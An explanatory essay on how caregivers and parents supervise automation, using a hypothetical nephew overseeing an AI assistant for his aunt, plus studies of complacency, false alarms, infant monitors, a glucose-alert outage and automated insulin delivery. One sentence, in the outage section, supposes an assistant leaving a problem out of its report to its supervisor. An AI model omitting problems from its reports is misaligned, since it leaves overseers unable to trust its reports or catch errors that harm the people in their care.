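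Gawron favours the engineer William Rouse's explanation that doing a task yourself helps you notice failures only if the task provides clues and you have enough attention left to use them. Otherwise it just adds work. When Daniel used to ring the pharmacy, the pharmacist might say "I see the doctor has changed this one". He resented the ten-minute call, but it told him things he had not thought to ask. Now the assistant saves him the call, so he no longer gets those clues.

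### Are some people more complacent than others?

If so, a family could at least choose its supervisor well. Indramani Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman devised a 20-item questionnaire to measure "complacency potential". One item is about whether people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers. In the experiment that Lee and See cite, high scorers caught nearly three times as large a share of the failures as low scorers did, although they might be expected to monitor badly.

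That result needs careful interpretation. It probably comes from Singh and colleagues' *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (1993), which tested 24 people without flying experience. The high scorers seemed to do better as a group, but within that group, people with higher scores caught fewer failures (a correlation of −0.42). If there were 12 high scorers, a correlation of that size would turn up by chance about one time in six, so this trend is weak evidence too.

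Gawron reports that in a larger NASA study, of 40 students, those who scored above the median for complacency did worse at monitoring, as one might guess, and also at a tracking task they did by hand. Complacency scores correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (0.60) and with everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs (0.71). These correlations suggest that the questionnaire partly measures general inattentiveness, not just attitudes to machines. This evidence doesn't justify choosing caregivers by questionnaire or assuming that a sceptical caregiver will check more carefully.

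### What this predicts for Daniel

Daniel has competing tasks, an assistant with a steady record, and a screen where a wrong refill looks like a right one. Parasuraman and Riley's account therefore predicts that he will check less after the first weeks, and that he will miss errors he would have caught if reading the list were his only job. It also predicts that he will watch a better assistant less closely.

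A better assistant can leave Maria better off even if Daniel checks it less. Suppose the assistant makes ten errors a week and Daniel catches seven, so three get through. If an update reduces the errors to two and he stops checking altogether, two get through. His complacency wastes part of the improvement, but it can't outweigh an improvement this large unless the remaining errors are more serious.

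The laboratory results also may not transfer directly to Daniel's situation. Participants watched gauges continuously for half an hour at a time and could expect failures every few minutes, whereas Daniel reads a list when he chooses, over months. He can find a double payment without staying alert from minute to minute, because it will still be on the list at bedtime, but he does need to look before the car leaves for the clinic.

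*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of people who receive advice from AI in risky or uncertain situations. Only one study deliberately exposed participants to the AI's errors and measured what they did next. Their stated trust fell more than their reliance did. In another study, describing the situation as riskier changed participants' stated trust more than their reliance on the advice.

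Vic Riley had similarly found, with older automation, that a third of the pilots in his experiment kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing. If caregivers behave the same way, Daniel could be annoyed about a taxi on the wrong day, tell his sister he no longer trusts the app, and keep approving its bookings.

*Plan-Then-Execute*, by Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025), comes closer to Daniel's situation because it tested an AI agent that acts rather than one that only gives advice. In the study, 248 people supervised the agent on six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent drew up a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. This worked well when the plan was good and people took part in carrying it out, but people too easily trusted plans that only looked plausible. That fits automation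 bias better than complacency, since the participants had the plan in front of them. The task was also short and mistakes had no real consequences, so the experiment cannot show whether people stop checking after two months.

Usage data can show change over time, though mostly for software developers. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Taken alone, this difference fits the drift that the complacency research predicts.

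But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looked wrong. (People who found the agent untrustworthy may also have left before they became experienced users.) Supervising this way can be sensible for a programmer, because faulty code often fails visibly and most mistakes can be undone. Daniel could let his assistant work by turning on automatic approval, but he would still have to notice when something was wrong. When the assistant refills a prescription at an old dose, nothing on his phone gives him a reason to interrupt.

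The evidence on AI agents supports the prediction that people approve more freely as they gain experience. It doesn't establish whether they catch fewer errors as a result, and none of it comes from caregivers supervising an agent for someone else.

### When checking less is the sensible choice

Neville Moray, who had run the plant experiments with Lee, argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Nobody can watch every gauge at once, so even an operator who checks each one as often as its failure rate warrants will miss failures that come and go between checks. To show that operators are complacent, he said, a researcher must work out how often an ideal monitor would check and then show that the operators checked less often. Most of the experiments above counted missed failures instead.

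The objection is a good one, but it does not fully explain the 1993 results. The alternating routine missed an average of 28% of malfunctions, compared with 12.5% and 44% for the two constant routines. If people had adjusted how often they looked to the failure rate, the group with the worst routine should have looked most often, and the alternating group should have ranked between the other two. Instead, the alternating group did best and the other two did equally badly. A defender of Moray could reply that it is rational to look more often at something that keeps changing. This might explain the alternating group's performance, but it is harder to see how it justifies hardly watching a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions.

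By Moray's reasoning, a caregiver should weigh the likely harm of an error against the burden of checking for it. A check can miss an error, so the caregiver also has to consider the chance of catching it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of actions are wrong, a check catches half of the errors, and an error does $300 of harm. Each check then prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $300, or $3, of harm. If Daniel values the minute it takes at 50 cents, he should check.

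Now suppose he believes that only 0.2% of actions are wrong. He then values a check at 30 cents and skips it, which is rational given his belief. A check would seem worth a minute of his time only if he thought at least one action in 300 was wrong. His estimate is likely to be too low when Maria cannot tell him about errors.

The same calculation is also a reason not to check everything equally. In the table of Maria's week, where ten actions in 100 were wrong, transport and refills made up 30 actions and contained eight of the ten errors. Daniel could read those 30, ignore the messages and bills, and cut his checking from an hour and forty minutes to half an hour. Ignoring the other 70 actions would not be complacent, though an observer might think so. But he can only do this if he knows which jobs the assistant does badly.

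There are other ways to arrive at 30 cents:

| Daniel's situation | Error rate he assumes | Chance he catches an error | Harm he counts | Value of a check to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed and careful | 2% | 50% | $300 | $3.00 |
| Underestimates the error rate | 0.2% | 50% | $300 | $0.30 |
| Only glances at the screen | 2% | 5% | $300 | $0.30 |
| Feels a tenth of Maria's loss | 2% | 50% | $30 | $0.30 |

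Daniel doesn't check in any of the last three rows. He is wrong about the assistant only in the second, where knowing the correct error rate would change his mind. In the third, he is right that a glance isn't worth the minute it would take. To make checking worthwhile, he would need either more attention or a screen that made errors stand out. One remedy researchers have tried for lapses of attention is a short return to doing the job by hand.

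The fourth row is the hard case for Moray's defence. Daniel is right to skip the check if only his own losses count. A pilot who makes this calculation is aboard the aircraft, so the amount of checking that is best for the pilot is at least roughly best for the passengers too. When Daniel skips, he saves 50 cents' worth of his time but deprives Maria of a check worth $3 to her.

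## Disuse, false alarms and the meaning of silence

An assistant can spare Daniel some of that checking by alerting him when something looks wrong. It might flag a refill that differs from the last one, or ring his phone when a door sensor suggests that Maria has gone out at night. He then has to decide how to respond to an alert and what to conclude when none comes. Ignoring alerts that are worth answering, or switching them off, is disuse.

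Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse mainly to false alarms, and they put much of the blame on how designers set the alarm's threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real events but also produces more false alarms. Designers often set it without considering the base rate, which is how often the event happens.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose Maria goes out at night once in 200 nights on average. The alarm sounds on 95% of the nights when she goes out and on 5% of the nights when she stays in. These invented figures describe a good detector. Over 4,000 nights, it would perform like this:

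| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria goes out | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Maria stays in | 199 | 3,781 | 3,980 |
| Total | 218 | 3,782 | 4,000 |

Only 19 of the 218 alarms are true, or about one in 11. The detector gives a false alarm on 5% of quiet nights, but there are 199 quiet nights for every night Maria goes out. In a year, Daniel's phone would ring on about 20 nights, and on about 18 of them Maria would be at home.

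A designer could easily miss this, because a test on 100 nights when the person went out and 100 when they stayed in would produce 95 true alarms and five false ones, which would make the alarm look excellent.

The problem is common wherever the danger is rare. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings, so operators respond slowly or not at all. Parasuraman and two colleagues make the same point about collision warnings for drivers in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997). Wickens and Colcombe (2007) write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that well over half of the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft.

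Designers usually choose a low threshold because they assume that missing an event is worse than raising a false alarm. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more events. Suppose the detector's signal follows two bell curves of equal width, one for nights when Maria stays in and one for nights when she goes out, as in the standard theory of signal detection. If the designers raise the threshold until only 0.5% of the nights she stays in trigger the alarm, it will catch 76% of her outings instead of 95%.

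| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Outings detected | 95% | 76% |
| Quiet nights with a false alarm | 5% | 0.5% |
| Alarms in a year | 20 | 3 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 9% | 43% |
| Chance that Maria is out on a silent night | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 830 |

The better threshold for Maria depends on how Daniel responds. If he answers every alarm, she is safer with the low threshold. But 20 calls a year may lead him to ignore some of them. If he ignores more than about one in five, but would answer all three calls at the high threshold, she is safer with the high threshold. A designer who considers only the detector will therefore tend to set the threshold too low.

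Ignoring the alarm may still be a mistake. The chance that Maria is out is 1 in 200 on any given night but 1 in 11 when the alarm sounds, more than 17 times higher. If Daniel answered only half of the alarms over those 4,000 nights, he would sleep through nine or ten outings that the detector had caught, while the detector itself would miss one.

Daniel also has a harder time than most operators checking whether an alarm is true. In a typical experiment, the participant can glance at a gauge. Daniel can ring Maria, but if she doesn't answer, she could be asleep or out, and he may have to drive across town at three in the morning to find out.

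He also cannot always tell afterwards whether an alarm was true. Maria may have gone out, come back and forgotten about it by the time he arrives, and he would then count a true alarm as false. If he misjudged one true alarm in three this way, about one alarm in 17 would seem true to him instead of one in 11, and he would have even less reason to get out of bed for the next one.

### Errors, expectations and self-confidence

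People also reject automation that they know makes fewer mistakes than they do. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three-quarters of a second. A computer aid judged the same photographs, but the students saw its answers only after giving their own. At the end they chose whether a small reward would depend on their own answers or the aid's. Among students who had learned that the aid far outperformed them, 81% still chose their own answers.

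In a related experiment, the students saw the aid's answer first, and they relied on the aid too much rather than too little. They were wrong on 27% of the photographs that the aid got wrong, compared with 13% of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that people who see the aid's answer first tend towards misuse, while people who decide first tend towards disuse. The two experiments are hard to compare directly, because one measured judgements of each photograph and the other measured a single choice at the end.

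Still, Daniel faces both situations. When he approves refills, he sees the assistant's proposal before he has thought about the refill. When he decides whether to keep the assistant for another year, he compares its record with what he thinks he could do himself. So he could approve too much every week and then cancel a service that Maria would be better off with.

Early disuse may be hard to reverse. In Lee and Moray's simulated plant, some operators favoured manual control and others favoured the automatic controllers. Dzindolet and colleagues report that once operators had assigned a subsystem to manual or automatic control, they rarely changed it during that session, even after a fault. If caregivers behave similarly, one who goes back to ringing the taxi firm after the assistant makes a mistake in its first week may never use it again. He would no longer see it get bookings right, so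 he would have no reason to reconsider.

Later research found that people become much less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. This may be because, as Dzindolet's group proposed, people expect automation to be almost perfect, so they notice its errors more.

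But people do not dislike algorithms in general. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Those participants had mostly not watched the algorithm fail. Daniel may trust the assistant too much at first and too little later, and the errors he happens to see will influence when he changes his mind.

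### Does knowing the person lead to more disuse?

The students in these experiments had no special knowledge of the photographs, but Daniel has known Maria all his life. He knows that she drinks tea, hates the back seat of a car, and says yes on the phone to end the call. It seems plausible that this knowledge would make him surer of his own judgement and quicker to overrule the assistant.

Two findings support that suspicion. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) cites research in which people who received more information about a task gained more confidence than accuracy. A caregiver who has known someone for years has a great deal of information about them. Wickens and Colcombe note that people's dependence on automation varies with how obvious its errors are. They cite a study by Poornima Madhavan and colleagues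 in which failures on tasks that people found easy undermined their trust. If the assistant wrongly orders coffee for Maria, Daniel will spot the error at once and may think less of the whole system, although a mistake with coffee is weak evidence about whether it gets her tablets right.

Wiczorek and Meyer's own results suggest the opposite. They had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones by the length of a bar on a screen, first alone and then with an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Working alone, the students could tell the products apart at a level equivalent to being right about 81% of the time. Without feedback on each decision, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students had done alone, so they clearly underused it. Those with the worse aid did slightly worse than students had done alone, because they followed some of its bad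 advice.

Wiczorek and Meyer found no correlation between students' higher self-confidence and lower reliance on the aid, which is evidence that self-confidence did not cause the disuse. Prior trust in the aid did predict how far the students accepted its "pass" signals, though it explained only about 10% of the variation. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that the students saw themselves as part of a team and felt they ought to contribute, whether or not their contribution helped.

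That explanation may fit caregivers even better than students. A nephew who leaves everything to an assistant may feel he is neglecting his aunt, and he may change a booking now and then just to have done something for her. If so, telling him the assistant is more accurate than he is would do little to stop him.

Overruling the assistant is disuse only if the assistant would have done better. Daniel is probably the better judge of what to write to Maria's sister, so overruling a stiff message would be good supervision. His knowledge gives him no such advantage in judging a dose. He may feel equally sure about both, which would be a failure of functional specificity. Experiments with bars and photographs cannot show how common this is among caregivers, so the prediction that familiarity increases disuse remains untested.

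When the computer told students after each decision whether they had been right, those with the better aid relied on it more, and their performance rose to the equivalent of about 89%. The feedback did not help students with the worse aid. Someone has to know the right answer to give such feedback, and Daniel often has nobody who does.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

Joachim Meyer, who worked on that experiment, had earlier distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance on silence is taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. Daniel complies when he gets up after an alarm and drives to Maria's flat, and he relies on silence when he sleeps through the night without phoning her.

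Both terms describe what a person does, not why. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* recommends them because researchers can observe behaviour without guessing at the attitude behind it. If Daniel rings Maria on a night when the alarm is silent, he may distrust the alarm, or he may just want to hear her voice.

The distinction implies that false alarms should reduce compliance, because they make the alarm less believable, and misses should reduce reliance on silence. Someone who has had many false alarms but no misses should answer the alarm more slowly but still sleep soundly when it is quiet.

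In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students. Each kept a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching for failures on a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge failed on half of the trials. One group had no aid and a second had a perfect one. A third had an aid that caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth had an aid that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Dixon and colleagues told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

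Misses affected students as Meyer's distinction predicts. Students with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge closely when the aid was silent and accepted only 5% of its misses. When its alarm sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds).

False alarms had a broader effect. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm from the aid that gave many false ones, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also steered worse than the perfect-aid group while the aid was silent, which suggests they were watching the gauge then too. They didn't need to, because this aid never missed a failure and they knew what kind of error it made.

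Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations for the wider damage from false alarms. The most relevant to caregivers is that people notice false alarms immediately but may notice a miss late or not at all. People annoyed by false alarms may then decide that the whole system is bad, without considering what kind of error it makes.

Wickens and Colcombe found a case where people benefited from an alert that gave more false alarms. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots steered with a joystick while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. One experiment's alert made ten misses and ten false alarms per 80 aircraft, and the other's made four misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots with the second alert were slower to respond in some conditions, but they steered better and were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully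 explain the size of the improvement.

They also warn against applying the result to rarer dangers. Half of the aircraft in their experiments were on a collision course, so about 70% of the second alert's alarms were true. In the example of Maria's outings, only 9% of the alarms are true. The results from these pilots therefore don't show that a family will get used to an alarm that is nearly always wrong.

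The effect of false alarms can depend on whether people understand them, as well as on how many there are. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator, most of them with a collision warning. For two groups, only five of 17 warnings came with a real threat. One group got the other 12 at random, while the other got them in situations that could have become dangerous, such as when a nearby car was parking. The random alarms lowered trust and compliance, whereas the alarms that drivers could understand increased both.

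So Daniel may forgive an alarm that went off because a neighbour opened Maria's door to return a dish, since it shows him that the sensor works. If the same alarm went off with no explanation, he would learn only that the system is unreliable. Counting both simply as false alarms would obscure this difference.

Evidence on the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding after too many false alarms, is also mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored warning cues whether the cues were mostly right or mostly wrong. Some of the earlier simulator studies it reviews found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. The safest conclusion is that false alarms often reduce compliance, but how much depends on the task and on whether people understand the false alarms.

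The prediction about misses has a bigger problem in Maria's case. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial, so students who had missed a failure found out within 30 seconds. If Maria goes out without triggering an alarm, comes home and forgets, Daniel gets no such feedback. He learns of nearly all the false alarms, because they wake him, but of few of the misses. Misses will therefore do little to reduce his reliance on silence, however many there are, while false alarms will keep reducing his compliance.

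He would come to think, mistakenly, that the system was oversensitive but safe, and he might ask for a higher threshold. That would give him quieter nights, but on the figures above it would make a silent night more than four times as risky for Maria.

### Two infant monitors

Infants cannot report errors, and many parents buy devices marketed for monitoring them. In 2018, researchers led by Chris Bonafide of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia published a test of two such devices in the medical journal *JAMA*. The Owlet Smart Sock 2 and the Baby Vida both measured a baby's blood oxygen and pulse through the skin of the foot and sent the readings to a parent's phone. The devices take no action for the child, but parents have to interpret their alarms and silence just as Daniel does.

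According to Medical Xpress' *Two consumer baby monitors show worrisome results in measuring vital signs* (2018), the test involved 30 hospital patients aged six months or younger. Each wore a hospital monitor on one foot and a consumer monitor on the other. HealthDay (2018) gives the detection rates, from which the rates of false readings follow:

| | Owlet Smart Sock 2 | Baby Vida |
|---|---|---|
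| Low oxygen readings detected | 88.8% | 0% |
| Normal oxygen readings shown as low | 14.3% | 0% |
| Slow pulse readings detected | 0% | 0% |
| Normal pulse readings shown as slow | 0% | 17.7% |

While the Owlet was being tested, the hospital monitor recorded low oxygen in 12 infants. The Owlet showed at least one low reading for all 12, but for five of them it also showed normal oxygen at least once while the level was low. While the Baby Vida was being tested, 14 infants had low oxygen, and it didn't detect low oxygen in any of them. It also showed a slow pulse in 14 infants whose pulse was normal.

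A parent using the Baby Vida could have learned that its pulse readings were unreliable by finding the baby healthy after each frightening number. The parent would have had no comparable way to discover that the device missed low oxygen. In this test, the Baby Vida showed normal oxygen whatever the true level, so its normal readings carried no information about the baby's oxygen. Bonafide told Carroll, a reporter for Reuters Health, that he worried such devices could give parents a false sense of security when a baby is sick.

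The Owlet's figures illustrate the base-rate problem. If one reading in 200 from a baby were truly low, only about 3% of the low readings on the phone would be correct. That estimate is too harsh for a healthy baby at home, because a single low reading may not trigger an alarm and sick infants probably have more readings close to the limit. But low oxygen is also rarer in healthy babies, which makes a low reading even less likely to be correct.

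Kurt Workman, Owlet's co-founder and chief executive, replied on the day of publication. Owlet (2018) argued that the sock was for healthy babies asleep at home, that the researchers had not reported whether the infants were moving, and that testing two sensors on opposite feet broke industry standards. It also pointed out that the researchers had not checked the hospital monitor against arterial blood. In the company's own tests, the sensor's typical error was 2.4 percentage points against blood samples in adults and 2.0 points against a hospital monitor in babies.

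Some of these objections are fair. Movement can disturb the readings, and without blood samples nobody can be certain which device was right in a close case. But a typical error of two points can still cause many wrong classifications, because a sensor that reads two points too high will show a baby just below the limit as normal.

Owlet also called the infants high-risk and mainly "late premature", but the median gestational age it gave was 39 weeks, which is full-term. NEJM Journal Watch adds that the researchers excluded infants born before 34 weeks and that the patients were not critically ill. The maker of the Baby Vida did not respond when Good Morning America tried to reach it for *Parents cautioned about using monitors to prevent SIDS after new study*, and its website appeared to be down.

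Later tests of Owlet's socks were more favorable, though still mixed. *The Accuracy of a Commercial Wearable Neonatal Home‐Monitoring Device* (2026) compared the Smart Sock 3 with hospital equipment in 66 infants. The sock rarely gave false readings of longer episodes of low oxygen or slow pulse, but its oxygen readings agreed only moderately with the hospital's.

American regulators acted after the monitors had gone on sale. Neither monitor had authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2018. In October 2021 the agency sent Owlet a warning letter for marketing the Smart Sock as a medical device without authorisation, and the company stopped selling it in the United States. The FDA authorised a successor, the Dream Sock, in November 2023.

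In September 2025 the FDA's *Do Not Use Unauthorized Infant Devices for Monitoring Vital Signs* warned parents against unauthorised monitors, because many still on sale had never gone through the agency's evaluation. Owlet responded that the Dream Sock was the only authorised over-the-counter infant monitor then available. Authorisation gives parents better grounds for trusting a device's accuracy, but low oxygen is still rare in healthy babies, so most of an authorised monitor's alarms can be false.

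### The Dexcom Follow outage

An accurate monitor can also fall silent because its connection has failed. Dexcom makes glucose sensors for people with diabetes. A sensor under the skin sends readings to the child's phone or a handheld receiver, and an app called Follow relays the readings and alerts over the internet to a parent's phone. A low glucose level at night can cause a seizure, and a young child may sleep through the alarm beside the bed. Many parents therefore slept with Follow switched on and relied on it to wake them. (Some parents also override the automated insulin systems that use such readings, which is a different kind of supervision.)

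From 30 November to 2 December 2019, Follow stopped relaying glucose alerts to parents and did not notify them that the service had failed. The sensors and the children's own devices kept working, but a parent in another room had a silent phone, just as on a night when the child's glucose stayed in range.

If a dangerous low is as likely as one of Maria's outings, one night in 200, and the alert is as accurate as her alarm, the chance of a dangerous low on a silent night is about 1 in 3,800 while the system is working. During an outage, every night is silent whether or not the child has a low, so the chance returns to 1 in 200, about 19 times what the parent believes it to be. Many children have dangerous lows more often than this, so the true risk could be higher.

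Relying on silence is, on average, a reasonable choice for parents. If the service failed without notice on one night in every 100, the average risk on a silent night would rise only from 1 in 3,800 to about 1 in 3,200. Most parents would accept that increase to be able to sleep.

An average failure rate doesn't show how failures cluster. Ordinary misses are scattered, and the alarm works again the next night, whereas an outage disables every family's alarm at once and keeps it off. Among 10,000 families with the odds above, a three-night outage would leave about 150 events without an alarm, compared with seven or eight from ordinary misses over the same period.

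Temporal specificity, the speed with which trust follows changes in a system, doesn't help these parents, because they had no sign of the failure that should have lowered their trust within minutes. An assistant that leaves a problem out of its report to Daniel puts him in the same position.

It would take a parent weeks to notice from a quiet phone that Maria's alarm had failed. When the alarm works, it rings about once every 18 nights, nearly always falsely, so three silent nights in a row are normal. Daniel would have to wait 54 nights before an unbroken silence became less than 5% likely with a working alarm. If the alarm rang falsely every other night, he would become suspicious of silence within a week, but he would probably have switched the alarm off by then.

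## Parents supervising automated insulin delivery

Some parents of children with type 1 diabetes supervise both a machine that raises alarms and one that acts on its own. These children make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system measures their glucose, works out how much insulin they need, and pumps it in. Too much insulin can cause a seizure within hours, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

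These parents are in much the same position as Daniel, because they supervise the system and the child bears most of the harm. Young children are often unaware that their glucose is low (Ware, Allen and colleagues, 2022, *A Randomized Closed-loop Trial in Very Young Children with Type 1 Diabetes*). They are also less able to say that they need treatment (Wadwa, Reed and colleagues, 2023, *Trial of Hybrid Closed-Loop Control in Young Children with Type 1 Diabetes*).

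### From sensor to pump

Ware and colleagues' trial, KidsAP02, tested a system that works as follows:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose and sends readings to a smartphone every few minutes.
2. An app on the phone predicts where the child's glucose is heading and adjusts the background supply of insulin.
3. The phone sends the new rate to a pump, which delivers the insulin under the skin.
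4. An alarm sounds if glucose goes above or below limits that the parent has chosen.
5. At meals, the parent enters the carbohydrates and starts a larger dose. Engineers call the system a "hybrid" because it leaves this step to a person.

Parents can also change the algorithm's target glucose level. Fuchs and Hovorka (2021) report in *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People* that the app's standard target is about 105 mg/dL and that users can set it anywhere from 80 to about 200. If the app loses contact with the sensor or the pump, it stops adjusting the insulin automatically.

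Unlike Daniel, the parents in these studies had some preparation, though they had no technical background in the algorithm. Their children had used insulin pumps for at least three months before KidsAP02 began, and families had to show that they could use the trial's devices safely before the comparison started.

### How parents came to trust the system

Parents watched the system closely at first. Lawton, Blackburn and colleagues (2019), in *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, interviewed 24 people (nine parents, ten adult patients and five adolescent patients) before they started using a system and again three months later. Many participants expected to check constantly and to override the system if they had doubts. One parent described it as "delivering deadly insulin into my son". Participants typically spent several weeks studying the system's graphs, then relaxed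 as they saw it respond to high and low glucose faster than they could.

The same thing happened within days in CREATE, a New Zealand trial of a system whose software was developed and freely shared by patients. For *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes*, Burnside, Haitana and colleagues (2023) spoke to five adult patients, five children aged 10 to 16, and five family members. Some of the adults and parents admitted overriding the system when they doubted it, and later judged this counterproductive. Interviews with 32 patients after another trial also showed that patients tried to override the system when they lacked trust in it, and that those who trusted it had less work and less stress.

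Overriding can do harm because the parent and the algorithm may both respond to the same problem. Suppose a child's glucose rises after lunch because the parent forgot the meal dose. The algorithm increases insulin. If the parent then gives the full dose, the child gets insulin twice for the same meal, and glucose may later fall too low. Fuchs and Hovorka warn about late meal doses for this reason. Some systems also learn from the previous few days, so a parent's corrections can affect what they learn.

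The parents' hindsight is weak evidence that they should have left the system alone. One parent told Lawton and colleagues that glucose control became much better once the parent stopped interfering. But the algorithm was adapting to the child over the same period, so control might have improved anyway.

Understanding the algorithm also helped. Another parent did not understand why a child's glucose kept dropping during the school holidays, and tried to intervene. The parent then learned that the algorithm relied on data from the previous few days and needed time to adjust to a new routine. In Lee and See's terms, the parent's trust was then based on process as well as performance.

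A parent who knows about this delay may still need to interrupt the system. *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults* describes patients who became more active while their systems kept dosing for a less active life, which could cause several episodes of low glucose a day. When they asked for help, health services advised them to switch to manual mode until the system had adapted. These adults could feel and report their symptoms. A parent who has learned never to interfere could be slow to switch a small child's system to manual mode.

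### Less worry, and whether it was justified

*Reduced burden of diabetes and improved quality of life* (Musolino, Dovc and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the families of 20 children aged one to seven after six weeks of automated insulin delivery. In 18 families (90%), the parent said they worried less about the child's glucose, and the same number said they had less trouble sleeping. Some parents wanted to be able to override the system. The survey had no control group, and motivated families are more likely to join such trials.

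Many parents can also check the readings on their own phones when away from the child. *Parents' experiences of using remote monitoring technology to manage type 1 diabetes* draws on interviews with parents of 30 children in KidsAP02. Remote monitoring made them more confident about leaving the child with other people, and automated delivery increased that confidence. But some parents found they never got a break from caring.

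Parents are right to worry less only if the child is safer. KidsAP02 is a good test of this because each of its 74 children was due to spend 16 weeks with automated delivery and 16 weeks without it, in random order. The children wore the same kinds of sensor and pump in both periods, with the automatic adjustment switched off in one. The difference in results between the two periods is therefore a fair estimate of what a child would lose if a parent gave up the automation but kept the devices.

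Glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the target range, for 71.6% of the time with automation and 62.9% without it. After statistical adjustment, the gain was 8.7 percentage points, or 125 minutes a day. Ware and colleagues also give separate results for day and night:

| | Night, automation on | Night, automation off | Day, automation on | Day, automation off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in target range (mean) | 82.2% | 66.3% | 66.2% | 61.1% |
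| Time below 70 mg/dL (median) | 2.8% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 4.3% |

About 76 of the 125 extra minutes came between midnight and 8 a.m., when parents most want to sleep. Children also spent less time with low glucose at night, so parents had good reason to worry less then.

During the day, low glucose was slightly more common with automation on. This may be chance, since the trial found no overall difference in time spent low, but the result gives parents no reason to watch less closely for low glucose at the playground. A parent who relaxed equally at all hours would trust the system too much by day, even though it is better than manual control overall. Parents' trust therefore needs some functional specificity, even for a device with one job.

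Wadwa and colleagues found a larger benefit among 102 American children aged two to five. Automated delivery increased time in range by 12.4 percentage points, or about three hours a day, compared with standard care. Some children in the standard-care group injected insulin instead of using a pump, so this figure isolates the algorithm's effect less well.

### Did parents rely too little or too much?

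The early overriding fits the account of disuse, but most parents kept using the system. In KidsAP02, the automation was on a median of 95% of the time. In Wadwa and colleagues' trial, two of the 68 children assigned to automated delivery never used it and three others stopped.

One likely reason is that a parent who overrides a dose still sees the readings and what the system does next, and can compare its decisions with their own. Daniel would lose that evidence if he went back to ringing the taxi firm. Trial volunteers had also agreed to keep using the system, which probably helped.

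Families abandoned an earlier system, Medtronic's 670G, in larger numbers. According to Fuchs and Hovorka, the main reasons were that it needed calibration four to six times a day and often dropped out of automatic mode. Children and adolescents were more likely than adults to stop using it. Workload caused this disuse, and telling families how accurate the algorithm was would not have reduced the number of finger-pricks.

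Alarms add to the burden. *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts* surveyed 838 users of diabetes technology. Those with automated delivery were more likely than those with only a sensor to have alarms several times a day (49% versus 32%) and to find them annoying often or always (about 40% versus 29%). People chose their own devices, so the automation may not explain these differences.

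Parents also appear to check less. Rankin, Kimbell and colleagues (2021), in *Adolescents' and their parents' experiences of using a closed-loop system*, interviewed 18 adolescents and 21 parents after at least a year of use. Parents worried less about miscounted or forgotten meals because they expected the system to correct the result. They also let their children do more without supervision. One parent doubted that her daughter did finger-prick tests at school unless her glucose was dropping or an alarm sounded, although trial participants were asked to test four times a day, before meals.

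Some of this reliance is justified, because the system corrects many mistakes. Being able to let a teenager go out with friends is also one of the benefits families want. Skipping the finger-pricks is riskier, because they are the only independent check on the sensor.

A parent's close supervision can make the child less careful. Lawton, Hart and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 adolescents and 19 parents for *Data Sharing While Using a Closed-Loop System*. Parents of children aged 11 to 13 checked the readings often, and one said her son "went a little bit lazy" because he knew she was checking. If she stopped checking, he might not notice for a while. Parents of the oldest adolescents had no access to the readings because their children had not allowed it.

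The most serious example comes from KidsAP02, where a child had a seizure while the system was working as intended. Ware and colleagues report that the parents had set the overnight target to 80 mg/dL without consulting the clinical team. Before the seizure, an alarm sounded every five minutes for three hours. The parents acknowledged the alarms but did not treat the low glucose.

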